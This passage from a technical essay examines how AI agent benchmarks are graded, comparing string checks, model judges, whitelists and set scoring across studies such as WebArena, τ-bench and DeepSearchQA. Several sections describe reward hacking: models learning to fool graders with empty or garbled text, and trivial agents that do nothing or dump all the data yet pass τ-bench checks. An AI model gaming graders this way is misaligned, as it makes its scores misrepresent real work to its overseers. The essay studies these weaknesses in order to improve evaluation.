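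The programs agreed with GPT-5.1 on 99.87% of replies from one agent. This is weak evidence about false acceptances, because nearly all the replies were right. The agent had a human-checked plan for every task, and GPT-5.1 failed only 11 of its 768 attempts. In a separate check of 200 attempts, a person agreed with the judge 98.5% of the time. The judge wrongly rejected one list of confirmation codes because they were in a different order from the reference. A program set to ignore order would have accepted the list.

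The researchers wrote most of these goals to have definite answers, so we can't conclude that programs can grade 99% of what people ask of agents.

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025) includes more open-ended work among its 870 data-analysis tasks, such as a report on student enrolment for a university's planning committee. If a task has a reference answer, a language model compares the agent's result with it and marks the result successful or unsuccessful. For open-ended tasks, a judge reviews a summary of everything the agent did and gives a score from 1 (major errors and no progress) to 5 (fully meets the goal). Hsu and colleagues call the first method automated evaluation, but it also relies on a model's judgement, so the choice is between two kinds of judging.

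Computer science undergraduates rated 400 randomly chosen attempts, and the grading system agreed with them on success or failure 93% of the time. But the ten agents tested succeeded only about 6% of the time on average. If the 400 attempts came evenly from all ten, a judge that marked every attempt a failure would have agreed with the students about 94% of the time.

### Calling a judge only when the program rejects

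*OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) grades answers to 360 questions about videos, images and sound recordings in two steps. The agent has to put its final answer between two tags, and a program checks whether it matches the reference answer exactly. If it does, it counts as correct. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3.2 judges it from the question, the reference answer and the last 20 words of the agent's output, and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect".

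The 20-word limit keeps the agent's long reasoning away from the judge, but it can also cut off the answer. If an agent names the right city and then adds 25 words of explanation, the judge won't see the city.

The order of the steps matters more. Take the earlier question about which month from January to May 2023 had the most successful orders, where the answer is January, and suppose that the judge never makes a mistake:

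| Reply | Correct? | Exact match, then judge | Substring match, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yes | Program accepts | Program accepts |
| The first month of 2023 | Yes | Judge accepts | Judge accepts |
| April, just ahead of January | No | Judge rejects | Program accepts |
| April | No | Judge rejects | Judge rejects |

The judge corrects the program's false rejection of "the first month of 2023". But if the program uses substring matching, it falsely accepts "April, just ahead of January", and even a perfect judge can't correct that error, because the judge only receives answers that the program rejected.

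An imperfect judge adds false acceptances of its own. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the program accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. Among the answers that reach the judge, let a′ be the share of wrong ones that it accepts, and r′ the share of right ones that it rejects. For the two steps together,

false acceptance rate = a + (1 − a) × a′

false rejection rate = r × r′

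Having a judge recheck the answers a program rejects can't lower the rate of false acceptances or raise the rate of false rejections. Suppose the program accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones, and the judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers it rechecks and rejects 10% of the right ones. Adding the judge cuts false rejections from 14% to 1.4% but raises false acceptances from 1% to about 6%.

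Exact match is a sensible first step because a wrong answer is rarely identical to the reference. More elaborate programs can be riskier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic grading in training, describes a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. If the reference were 45,441, the checker would accept 45,442, and a judge that saw only rejected answers could not correct the mistake.

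In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of having a model recheck answers to mathematics questions that a rule-based program had rejected, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth. Adding the model raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points. More than 98% of accepted answers were right, compared with more than 99% for the rules alone. The answers that reach the model are hard to grade. A 7-billion-parameter model recovered 59% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, but 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A smaller model trained for this job recovered 86%, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

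*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples of both kinds of error. A strict program rejected the right answer "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put it in a box, a common way to mark a final answer. OpenAI's o3 accepted that answer, but it also gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct.

Accepting wrong answers does more harm in training, where a model can learn to produce answers that fool the grader. Huang and colleagues found that some graders trained to grade answers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit when used to train a model. Empty characters or garbled text could fool the graders that wrote out their reasoning. When a judge reviews only the answers that a first grader rejected, a wrong answer is accepted if it fools either of them.

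A builder who worries more about false acceptances can send the judge only the answers that the program accepts. If the program checks for the substring "January", the judge would catch the wrong answer "April, just ahead of January", but the correct answer "the first month of 2023" would still be rejected. Fixing both errors would require sending every answer to the judge, which would leave little use for the program.

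### Using both graders on one task

Some tasks require the agent both to do something and to report back. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 112 tasks on replicas of 11 popular websites, uses a different grader for each part. For actions, such as booking a flight, a program compares the site's stored data before and after the attempt, and every expected change must match exactly. For questions, a judge marks the agent's reply against a rubric written for that task. If the agent has to find an item's price, buy the item and report the final cost, it succeeds only if both graders pass it.

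When an answer must pass both graders, each one checks a different thing. The program confirms the purchase and the judge checks the reported cost, so neither can correct the other's mistakes. Requiring both passes also increases false rejections. If each grader independently fails 5% of good work, together they fail 9.75% of it.

*REAL* chooses the grader by the form of the result, which sends some questions that are easy to grade to the judge. For example, some questions ask how many restaurants belong to a category. The answer is a number, so something like *TimeWarp*'s number_match could grade it.

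A better reason to use a judge is that some requirements don't have a short answer. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, the benchmark CRMArena-Pro grades answers by exact match and uses GPT-4o to assess whether the agent handles confidential information properly. For research agents, Anthropic suggests exact match for questions like what a company's third-quarter revenue was. A judge can then check the rest of the report for unsupported claims and missing facts.

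### When a rigid check fails good work

Anthropic's guide gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made the results impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. The guide doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from better grading.

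A better program would have been enough to grade these answers, though the example is often a tempting argument for using a judge. The two numbers differ by about 0.005%, well within the 1% margin that Chandak and colleagues allow.

In another of Anthropic's examples, the evaluation organisation METR found tasks in one of its benchmarks that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Changing the kind of grader would not have helped, because a judge working from the same requirement would have made the same mistake.

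Anthropic also mentions a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. The guide calls the result a better solution for the user, but the grader may still have been right, since an airline might not want its agent to exploit loopholes in its rules.

Anthropic advises developers to look for such problems by reading the records of many attempts. The record of a failed attempt shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Developers who read only the failures will miss every wrong answer that the grader accepted.

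### Cost, repeatability and upkeep

Sorting in advance can leave very few answers to judge. *TimeWarp*'s two subjective goals, each in six website designs, account for only 12 of its 1,386 tasks. In *OmniGAIA*, the number of judged answers depends on the agent's accuracy, because almost every wrong answer goes to the judge. Gemini 3 Pro got 62.5% of the 360 questions right, leaving at least 135 answers for the judge, while Qwen3-Omni got 13.3% right, leaving at least 312. The first step therefore saves the most money on the strongest agents. In training, Huang and colleagues' second step added 25.7% to the running time.

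*TimeWarp* is also the easiest to repeat. Changing the judge could move an agent's score by at most 0.9 percentage points, since the judge decides only two of the 231 goals. *TimeWarp* also supports a smaller open-weight judge, Gemma 4 12B, which agreed with GPT-5.1 on 99.74% of the replies compared. *OmniGAIA*'s exact matches always give the same result, but its other verdicts depend on DeepSeek-V3.2.

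Random variation in a judge may matter less for an average than for a single task. Hsu and colleagues ran their grading system five times on 800 tasks by one agent. It gave the same verdict on success every time for 96.3% of the tasks, so the verdict changed at least once for about 30 tasks. But the average score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A developer could use the system to track an agent's overall progress, but should be more careful when using it to explain an individual failure.

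*TimeWarp*'s grading is repeatable but takes more upkeep. Every goal needs its own specification, which maintainers have to revise if the right answer changes. A faulty specification causes an error message instead of giving the agent a zero, so maintainers are more likely to notice it. A new *OmniGAIA* question needs only a reference answer, but its maintainers have to keep the same judge available or accept that scores from different years may not be comparable.

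State checks also depend on the website staying the same, so Garg and colleagues fix all the data and dates on their replicas. *WebDS* includes frozen copies of some of its sites and a version that runs on the live web, where a reference answer can become outdated.

### One score from two scales

The main objection to mixing graders is that the headline score may combine numbers that mean different things. A program might check whether a figure is correct, while a judge scores how well an explanation meets a rubric. *AgencyBench* (2026) puts both kinds of result on a scale from 0 to 10, but a 7 from a program isn't necessarily equivalent to a 7 from a judge.

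*OmniStepBench* (2026) specifies in advance whether a program, a judge or both will grade each task. When both do, it adds their scores using fixed weights. Suppose one agent gets all the figures right but explains them badly, so the program gives it 1 and the judge gives it 0.4. Another gets the figures wrong but explains them excellently, so it gets 0 from the program and 1 from the judge. With equal weights, the first agent wins 0.7 to 0.5. If the program counts for only 30%, the second wins 0.7 to 0.58.

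*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, chooses the weights in a more principled way. The more of a task's requirements depend on the user's preferences, the more the judge's score counts. But a reader who sees only the total still can't tell whether the assistant sent a message to the wrong person or just wrote it in the wrong tone.

The results of *WebDS* show what a combined score could hide. These are its three best agents by success rate, all of which use the Browser Use software with different models:

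| Model | Success rate | Average judge score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.2% | 2.144 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.2% | 2.044 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 2.171 |

GPT-5.1 succeeded far more often, but GPT-4o's average score was slightly higher, by 0.027. That difference may not mean much, although GPT-4o might have made more progress on the tasks it failed. Even converting the scores to percentages would require a choice. Dividing by 5 would give 20% to an agent that got the lowest mark on every task, whereas subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 would give it zero.

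Hsu and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the two measures separately, which takes no extra work. Separate reporting matters less for *TimeWarp*, where the judge decides so few goals, and for *OmniGAIA*, where both steps check whether the answer matches the same reference. *OmniGAIA*'s readers would still benefit from knowing how many answers each step accepted, because only the judge's share could change with a new judge. In *REAL*, readers can't tell from the best model's overall success rate of 41% whether it failed the combined tasks by taking the wrong action or by reporting the wrong result. Separate pass rates for the program and the judge would show this.

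## What to do when several different answers are right

If a benchmark's makers list five vegetarian lasagnas that fit a request, an agent that finds a sixth that also fits is marked wrong, whether a program or a model compares its reply with the list. Using both graders doesn't help, because both rely on the same incomplete list.

Benchmark builders disagree most about how to handle questions with several right answers. Some rewrite the question so that only one answer is right. Others ask for every right answer and score how many the agent finds, check whether the reply meets the stated conditions, or leave the decision to a judge.

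### Why whitelists are incomplete

Whoever writes a whitelist usually can't tell when it is complete. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from NQ-Open, a popular set of factual questions. For a question about Beijing's previous name, the list contains "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. Normalisation can't fix this, because "Jicheng" isn't another spelling of "Peking".

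Leaving correct answers off a whitelist hurts some agents more than others. If an agent answers a share p of the questions correctly, the whitelist contains a share c of its correct answers, and no wrong answers pass, its score is p × c. An agent that is right 60% of the time and tends to give the same familiar answers as the list's writers might have a c of 90%, for a score of 54%. A newer agent might be right 70% of the time but use less familiar sources and have a c of 70%. It would score 49% and rank below the first agent despite being right more often.

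Kamalloo and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when people regraded 12 systems' answers to 301 of the questions. EMDR², a specialised question-answering model, had the highest exact-match score, 53.2%. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that had seen some sample questions and answers, scored 33.9%. The human graders gave EMDR² 73.1% and InstructGPT 75.8%. But more than half of the right answers that exact match had rejected meant the same as a listed answer, so wording accounted for much of the gap between the exact-match and human scores.

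### Unjudged documents in information retrieval

Researchers who test search systems have the same problem with documents. Nobody can read every document in a large collection for every query, so TREC's organisers use pooling. They collect the top results from many systems, have assessors judge those, and treat all other documents as irrelevant. A later system gets no credit for relevant documents that no earlier system found.

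*BEIR* (2021), a collection of retrieval tests, measured how unjudged documents affected scores on searches about COVID-19. BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scored 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top. ANCE, a neural network that can match texts without shared words, scored 0.654. Assessors had never judged 6.4% of BM25's top ten results and 14.4% of ANCE's. After the researchers judged these documents, BM25's score rose to 0.668 and ANCE's to 0.735.

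When a test marks only some of the relevant passages as correct, how badly it misranks search systems depends on how those passages were chosen. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, built a test that aims to record every relevant passage, about 50 per query on average. They then hid all but one of these passages per query and ranked 12 search systems again. When they kept a random passage, only 3.2% of system pairs came out in the wrong order. When they kept the one that an existing search system found first, as test makers often do, 19.2% did. QLD, a word-matching method, came out best when BM25, another word-matching method, had picked the passages, and worst when certain neural systems had.

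A large and varied pool can prevent most of this. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) re-examined a TREC collection from 1999, long before neural search. Its pool came from 71 sets of results, some from people who had refined their searches by hand. Assessors judged another 3,842 documents, found by new systems and by older ones that had not contributed to the pool, and only 158 were relevant. Adding these judgments barely changed the ranking of 134 sets of results.

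Missing judgments don't explain every poor result by a new system. In a test of searching for arguments on controversial topics, assessors had judged at most half of each model's top ten results. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024), filling those gaps most helped neural models that match by meaning, but BM25 still scored highest.

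A whitelist should therefore be fairer if it draws on answers from many different agents and from people who search independently. But the 1999 collection took more than 1,700 judgments per topic, and few agent benchmarks could collect that many.

### Rewriting the question

A question with one right answer doesn't need a long list of accepted answers, but narrowing a question this way can change what it tests. One WebArena task originally asked for the main criticisms of a product. To answer it, an agent has to tell criticism from praise, notice when two customers describe the same fault in different words, and decide which faults matter most. ServiceNow's replacement asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. An agent could answer that by finding every review and filtering by rating, without understanding any of the complaints.

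Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *LiveAgentBench*. They collected questions people asked on social media, forums and question-and-answer sites, and turned them into 374 tasks, mostly in Chinese. Most of the original questions were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them to have short, fixed answers that a string check could grade. The best agent tested, Manus, solved 35.29% of the tasks, compared with 69.25% for people.

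An annotator might turn the question "Which phone should I buy for an elderly parent?" into a request for the lightest phone under a certain price with a certain screen size. The new question still tests whether an agent can search and compare specifications, but it no longer tests whether the agent can work out that weight, price and screen size matter, or trade them off against one another.

Li and colleagues try to limit such changes. They list the abilities that the old and new versions require, along with settings such as a browser or a government website, and rebuild the task if more than half don't match. This still allows a lot of change, and the list may not include an ability such as weighing priorities. They also admit that making the answers unique added unnatural details, so the tasks no longer match how people normally ask.

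Even then, the rewritten question may have a second answer. Two people answer each LiveAgentBench task independently, and a third steps in if they disagree. This catches ambiguity only when the first two choose different answers. If a question has two right answers and 90% of people give the better-known one, two people will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the question will usually pass.

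A stricter test is to ask what would rule out every other answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents that face misleading evidence, requires questions that involve selecting or ranking to have a defined set of candidates and sufficiently complete records. "Which supplier was cheapest?" meets this condition if the question names the suppliers and the agent can see all their prices. On the open web, there may always be a cheaper supplier. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) checked questions from BrowseComp against documents and found that some had several valid answers, although BrowseComp was meant to have short, fixed answers.

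### Asking for the whole set

A benchmark can ask for every right answer and give partial credit, instead of narrowing the question. Suppose the right answers are A, B, C and D, and an agent replies A, B and E. Under TREC's scoring for list questions, the reply has a precision of 2/3 (0.67), a recall of 2/4 (0.50) and an F1 score of 0.57.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) scores agents this way on 900 questions, although some have only one answer. One question asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether each item in the reply means the same as an item in the reference set, so different names for one country don't matter. Gupta and colleagues also report how often the agent's set is exactly right.

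| Agent | Exactly right | No right items | All right items plus wrong ones | F score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 76.9 |

GPT-5 got more answer sets exactly right than Gemini 3 Pro, although the difference is within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro has the higher F score, partly because it less often found nothing. Giving partial credit instead of requiring an exact match can therefore change which of two agents ranks higher. Scores have since risen. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives developers access to many models, reported in August 77.0% accuracy for Claude Opus 5 with one of the search tools it compared.

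Guessing can raise an agent's F score, although Gupta and colleagues write that the score strictly penalises agents that list many guesses. If a reply has N items, D of them right, and the reference set has S items, the formula simplifies to F = 2D/(N + S). Adding an item that has a probability q of being right changes the expected score to 2(D + q)/(N + S + 1), which is higher whenever q is greater than D/(N + S), or half the current F score. The agent that replied A, B and E should therefore add any guess with a better than 29% chance of being right. A reply with all four right items and four wrong ones would score 0.67, compared with that agent's 0.57. The share of exactly right sets doesn't reward such padding.

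Reporting precision and recall separately shows whether an agent tends to give wrong answers or miss right ones. In *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 0.64 for precision and 0.52 for recall across eight sets of research tasks. On one of these sets, 85% of what it returned was right, but it found only half of the reference items. Low recall may not matter to a user who wants one good example, but it would matter to a lawyer looking for every relevant precedent.

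Set scoring also depends on a complete reference set. If the test's makers missed a right answer, E, then the reply A, B and E should have had a precision of 1, a recall of 3/5 and an F score of 0.75. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues accept a set as complete if a document gives the full list or its size, or if the candidates come from a fixed group and somebody has checked every member. Set scoring suits the immunisation question because the countries of the world are such a group. It doesn't suit the lasagna question, which has no such group and may come from a cook who wants only one recipe.

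### Checking the conditions

A grader can check whether a lasagna recipe is vegetarian, contains zucchini and has at least four stars without comparing it to other recipes. An unusual answer then has the same chance of passing as a familiar one. TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, applied this approach to travel plans, which pass if they meet every constraint.

Madmoni, Zait and colleagues (2024), in *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, tested whether models can judge if an agent's response meets the constraints it was given. One of the worked examples they gave the models is a three-day trip with a limit of $150 a day. On the first day, meals and attractions cost 20 + 35 + 30 + 20 + 45, which is exactly $150. On the second they cost 20 + 15 + 20 + 30 + 30 + 45, or $160, so the plan fails whatever the third day costs.

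The test used 405 pairs of a constraint and a reply, taken from meal plans, workout plans and daily schedules. GPT-4o's verdict matched the human one on 97% of the pairs, while the other models ranged from 66% to 91%. Most models were worse at recognising broken constraints than satisfied ones. Madmoni and colleagues suspect that the models were misled by false claims in the replies, such as a plan labelled 2,000 calories whose meals added up to a different total. Most errors came from faulty reasoning, such as leaving out a relevant item, and fewer came from arithmetic.

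An error rate of 3% per constraint adds up when a plan has to pass every check. If the errors are independent, a plan that meets all ten of its constraints has a 74% chance of passing (0.97¹⁰), while a plan that breaks one of the ten passes about 2% of the time. The errors from strict checking by a model are therefore mostly false rejections, which become more common as users state more conditions. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, and a program can do the sums if the agent returns its prices as labelled data.

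The judges in this test took the figures in each reply as given. A plan with invented hotel prices could pass, so a real grader would also have to look up the prices. Some conditions, unlike "under $150 a day", are too vague to check. Madmoni and colleagues give the example of "a small budget". A plan can also meet every stated condition and still be bad, for example by scheduling three museums in a row for a family with toddlers.

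Programs that check properties can be too narrow as well. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures. In OSWorld, where programs inspect the state of a computer after the agent finishes, 14% of the audited failures were wrong verdicts, partly because the programs didn't recognise other valid solutions. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, which also uses programs to check the final state, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 12%.

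### Leaving it to a judge

A judge can accept an answer that nobody listed or wrote a check for. The question can therefore stay as the user asked it, but the judge has no reference, and judges without one did badly on the solar-cell questions.

*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of document search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that model judges labelled too many documents relevant. Their verdicts were still good enough to compare search systems by how near the top they placed relevant documents, but not by how many of the top ten documents were relevant. A lenient judge of agents' answers might likewise rank agents usefully by one measure and misleadingly by another.

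A judge can also correct a list of right answers instead of replacing it. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) studied MS MARCO, a search test. Of the queries they examined, 94% had only one passage recorded as the right answer. When a neural system ranked a different passage first, people preferred its choice to the recorded one 58.6% of the time. Their paper, *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, suggests comparing each new top result with the best known answer and replacing that answer if people prefer the new one. They tried this on 500 queries for about $1,000. Of the 16 systems compared, the one with the best original score fell to seventh place.

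The method carries over to whitelists, although these workers chose the better of two passages rather than deciding whether an answer was right. A judge would review only the answers that aren't on the list, the test's makers would add those the judge accepts, and a program would regrade every earlier agent with the longer list. Later agents that give the same answer would get the same verdict. A wrong answer, once accepted, would stay on the list until somebody noticed it, so a person should probably confirm each addition.

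### Answers that change with time

Flight prices are a different problem because the correct price changes, so adding yesterday's price to a whitelist would make the grading worse. A grader with an outdated reference price rejects an agent that reports the current price and accepts one that repeats the old price from memory.

The easiest remedy is to put a date in the question. Gupta and colleagues tie every DeepSearchQA question to a time or a fixed source, such as the World Bank's data for 2023. This settles which figure is right, but the web page that contains it may change or disappear, so they still expect to review the questions periodically.

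A benchmark can also give every agent the same fixed collection of documents to search instead of the live web, as *BrowseComp-Plus* does. *BrowseComp-Plus* had to drop 42 questions about distances on Google Maps, because saved pages can't replace a tool that calculates the distance between any two places.

If the data has to change, the test's makers can store a calculation instead of an answer, as Gruenbaum and colleagues do for their generated companies. For a flight price on the live web, a program and the agent would have to query the airline at almost the same moment, and the airline might still show them different prices.

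None of this helps if the agent can't reach the site. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 23 failures on AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and traced five to broken tasks. The causes included search engines that had shut down and tests meant to block automated visitors. Frozen copies of sites avoid such failures, but they can't show whether an agent is good at finding today's news. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding live questions, such as one about the current members of a parliamentary committee.

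### Weighing certainty against coverage

The main benefit of unique answers is that scores have a clear meaning. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) counts a reply as correct on four search benchmarks, including GAIA and BrowseComp, if it matches the reference after normalisation. It has no common criterion for research reports, so it follows the rules of one benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, which scores comprehensiveness, insight, readability and adherence to instructions, and assesses citations separately. Another benchmark could reasonably score other qualities.

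Keeping only questions with a single right answer makes a test narrower. Only 22.3% of WebVoyager's tasks had answers that its makers considered complete and stable, and Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those with a single answer. The tasks lost are mostly those that require choosing, such as picking one of several suitable hotels or deciding which complaints matter.

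This trade is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether a new version of an agent searches better than the last one, or who needs millions of reliable verdicts for training, but poor for a shop owner who wants to know whether an agent gives good advice. Many questions don't require it. If the user's conditions are explicit, a grader can check answers against them without changing the question, and if the right answers form a small, closed set, the agent can list them.

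For the rest, a benchmark could keep the original question alongside the rewritten one for a sample of its tasks and have people grade the answers to the original. If agents ranked in roughly the same order on the summary of complaints as on the list of two-star reviews, the list would be an acceptable substitute for comparing agents.

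## How often string checks get the verdict wrong

A program can reject a correct answer even when the question has only one. To find out how often this happens, people have to review an agent's attempts and compare their verdicts with the program's. Reviewers have mostly looked at attempts the program marked wrong, so there is better evidence on false rejections than on false acceptances.

### Right answers marked wrong

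WebArena-Lite is a faster-running subset of 165 WebArena tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt every task in four settings, with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on the steps involved. WebArena's grader marked the attempts, and people then reviewed every failure using the state of the website, screenshots and the agent's final answer.

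| Setting | Successes according to the grader | Successes after review | Recovered | Recovered, as a share of successes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 | 58 | 9 | 15.5% |
| 15 actions, guide | 49 | 61 | 12 | 19.7% |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 | 57 | 14 | 24.6% |
| 25 actions, guide | 51 | 63 | 12 | 19.0% |

The reviewers recovered 47 successes, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. The last column is the best guide to the false rejection rate. The grader had failed 47 of the 239 attempts that people counted as successful, or about one in five. It failed 468 attempts in all, about one in ten of them wrongly.

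The reviewers were fairly strict. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text, items in a different order if the task hadn't specified one, and website changes that the grader had missed. They rejected half-completed forms and answers that the visited pages didn't support. In one task, the agent entered the right dates for a February sales report but never ran it. The reviewers left the verdict as a failure, even though the agent's notes recorded substantial progress.

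Some of the 47 errors did not come from comparing text. WebArena's grader also checks the state of web pages, and in some of the recovered attempts the agent had changed a page correctly. In others, the agent had trouble ending the task. One agent found that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but then issued several malformed final commands, and the system recorded an error. A more flexible comparison of answers would not have fixed that. Gan and colleagues don't sort the 47 errors by cause, so the rate for string checks alone could be well below one in five.

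*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found a higher rate on the full WebArena. In 5 of the 23 failures it audited there (21.7%), the agent behaved acceptably but the answer matching rejected it. That is about twice the one in ten on WebArena-Lite, but with a sample of only 23, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. Across all five benchmarks in the audit, 10.7% of the failures were false rejections.

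String checks can reject far more right answers from agents that don't know what form of answer the program expects. In the NQ-Open regrading, for example, exact match had probably rejected more than half of InstructGPT's right answers. A false rejection rate therefore describes one grader, one set of questions and one agent, and may not hold for others.

### Wrong answers marked right

Nobody reviewed the 192 attempts that the grader had passed, so Gan and colleagues could not have found any false acceptances. For false acceptances to cancel out the 47 false rejections, about a quarter of those passes would have to be wrong. That seems unlikely, so the original scores were probably too low overall, but the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

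*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed every attempt that the scripts had marked as successful on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark of computer tasks, and found no mistakes. But the scripts rejected some good work. One task asks the agent to identify a photo of Mount Hua, a mountain in China, and rename the file after it. The whitelist included "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg" but not "Mount Huashan.jpg", so the agent failed when it used that name.

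Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, also found both kinds of error in τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents by checking the final state of a database and whether the agent's messages contain certain text. Three experts reviewed 112 attempts and disagreed with 11 of the verdicts, of which eight were false rejections and three were false acceptances. Correcting them all would raise the agent's score by five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points. On BFCL v4, where programs grade the function calls that agents make, the experts disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts. Some of the rejections on that benchmark were due to punctuation.

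One of the false rejections on τ²-Bench came from a wrong reference answer, though it looks like a typical string-matching error. A customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The program failed the agent because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling.

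In one false acceptance, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred them to a human without returning anything, and the program passed the attempt because it checked that the database was unchanged.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Researchers can test for a weak check by building an agent that does nothing useful and seeing how it scores, even if ordinary agents rarely exploit the weakness. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* while assessing ten benchmarks against a list of good practices, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

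According to the checklist, a string check should accept equivalent wording and tolerate redundant words, whether it compares whole answers or looks for substrings. Substring matching should also handle negation, since "not refundable" contains "refundable", and should fail an agent that lists every possible answer. The reference answer for substring matching should also be too complex to guess, which rules out one such as "4".

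WebArena and τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, both passed the two tests on wording and failed the three on substrings. Zhu and colleagues seem generous in passing WebArena on wording. They did so because the benchmark expects answers in a standard format, but they acknowledge in their appendix that its exact match can't handle alternative expressions, and the reviewers of WebArena-Lite later found right answers rejected for this reason. A good checklist score therefore means that a benchmark's designers took certain precautions, but the error rate still has to be measured.

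The most striking results are for τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues report that it overestimates performance by 38% because some references are trivial, and by 40% because agents can list every answer. Both figures apply only to the airline tasks, and they overlap almost completely, as the scores of the two trivial agents show:

| Agent | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation immediately | 38% | 6.0% |
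| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Difference | 2 points | 3.6 points |

Some of the requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse and leave the database as it is. These tasks don't require any particular text in the reply, so the agent that does nothing passes them. The agent that outputs all the data passes them too, along with a few tasks whose required text appears somewhere in the database. Only the last row is due to substring matching. The other 38 and 6 points come from checking the database but not the reply, and requiring the word "non-refundable" would have caught some of these cases.

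The percentages are also the scores of agents that deserved zero, so they don't mean that published scores were 38 points too high. A real agent that checks the ticket and refuses for the right reason deserves its pass. Suppose an agent does this on three quarters of the impossible airline tasks and gives up on the rest for some unrelated reason, without changing anything. Its score would be too high by 0.38 × 0.25, or 9.5 percentage points. Even so, a score near 38% is very weak evidence of skill, because an agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing.

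These results describe the benchmark as it stood in 2025. On its project page, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, UIUC Kang Lab announces a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38%. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released τ³-bench with corrected tasks in March 2026 and now mark the original as outdated.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena scores were 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points too high. (*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by ddkang about the same study, gives the lower figure as 1.6.) This estimate combines two weaknesses. The substring match lets replies full of irrelevant text pass, and the model judge accepts an empty reply on tasks whose reference is "N/A". In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues attribute the full 5.2 points to string matching, but they don't report the two effects separately, so the string check's contribution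 is unknown and could be much smaller.

Their worked example also shows an error by the judge. The task is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it. A string check for "63" would have rejected this reply.

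Together, the two studies suggest that WebArena's false rejections lower agents' scores more than its false acceptances raise them. But the studies tested different agents on different sets of tasks, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable correction.

### Why loosening a check trades one error for the other

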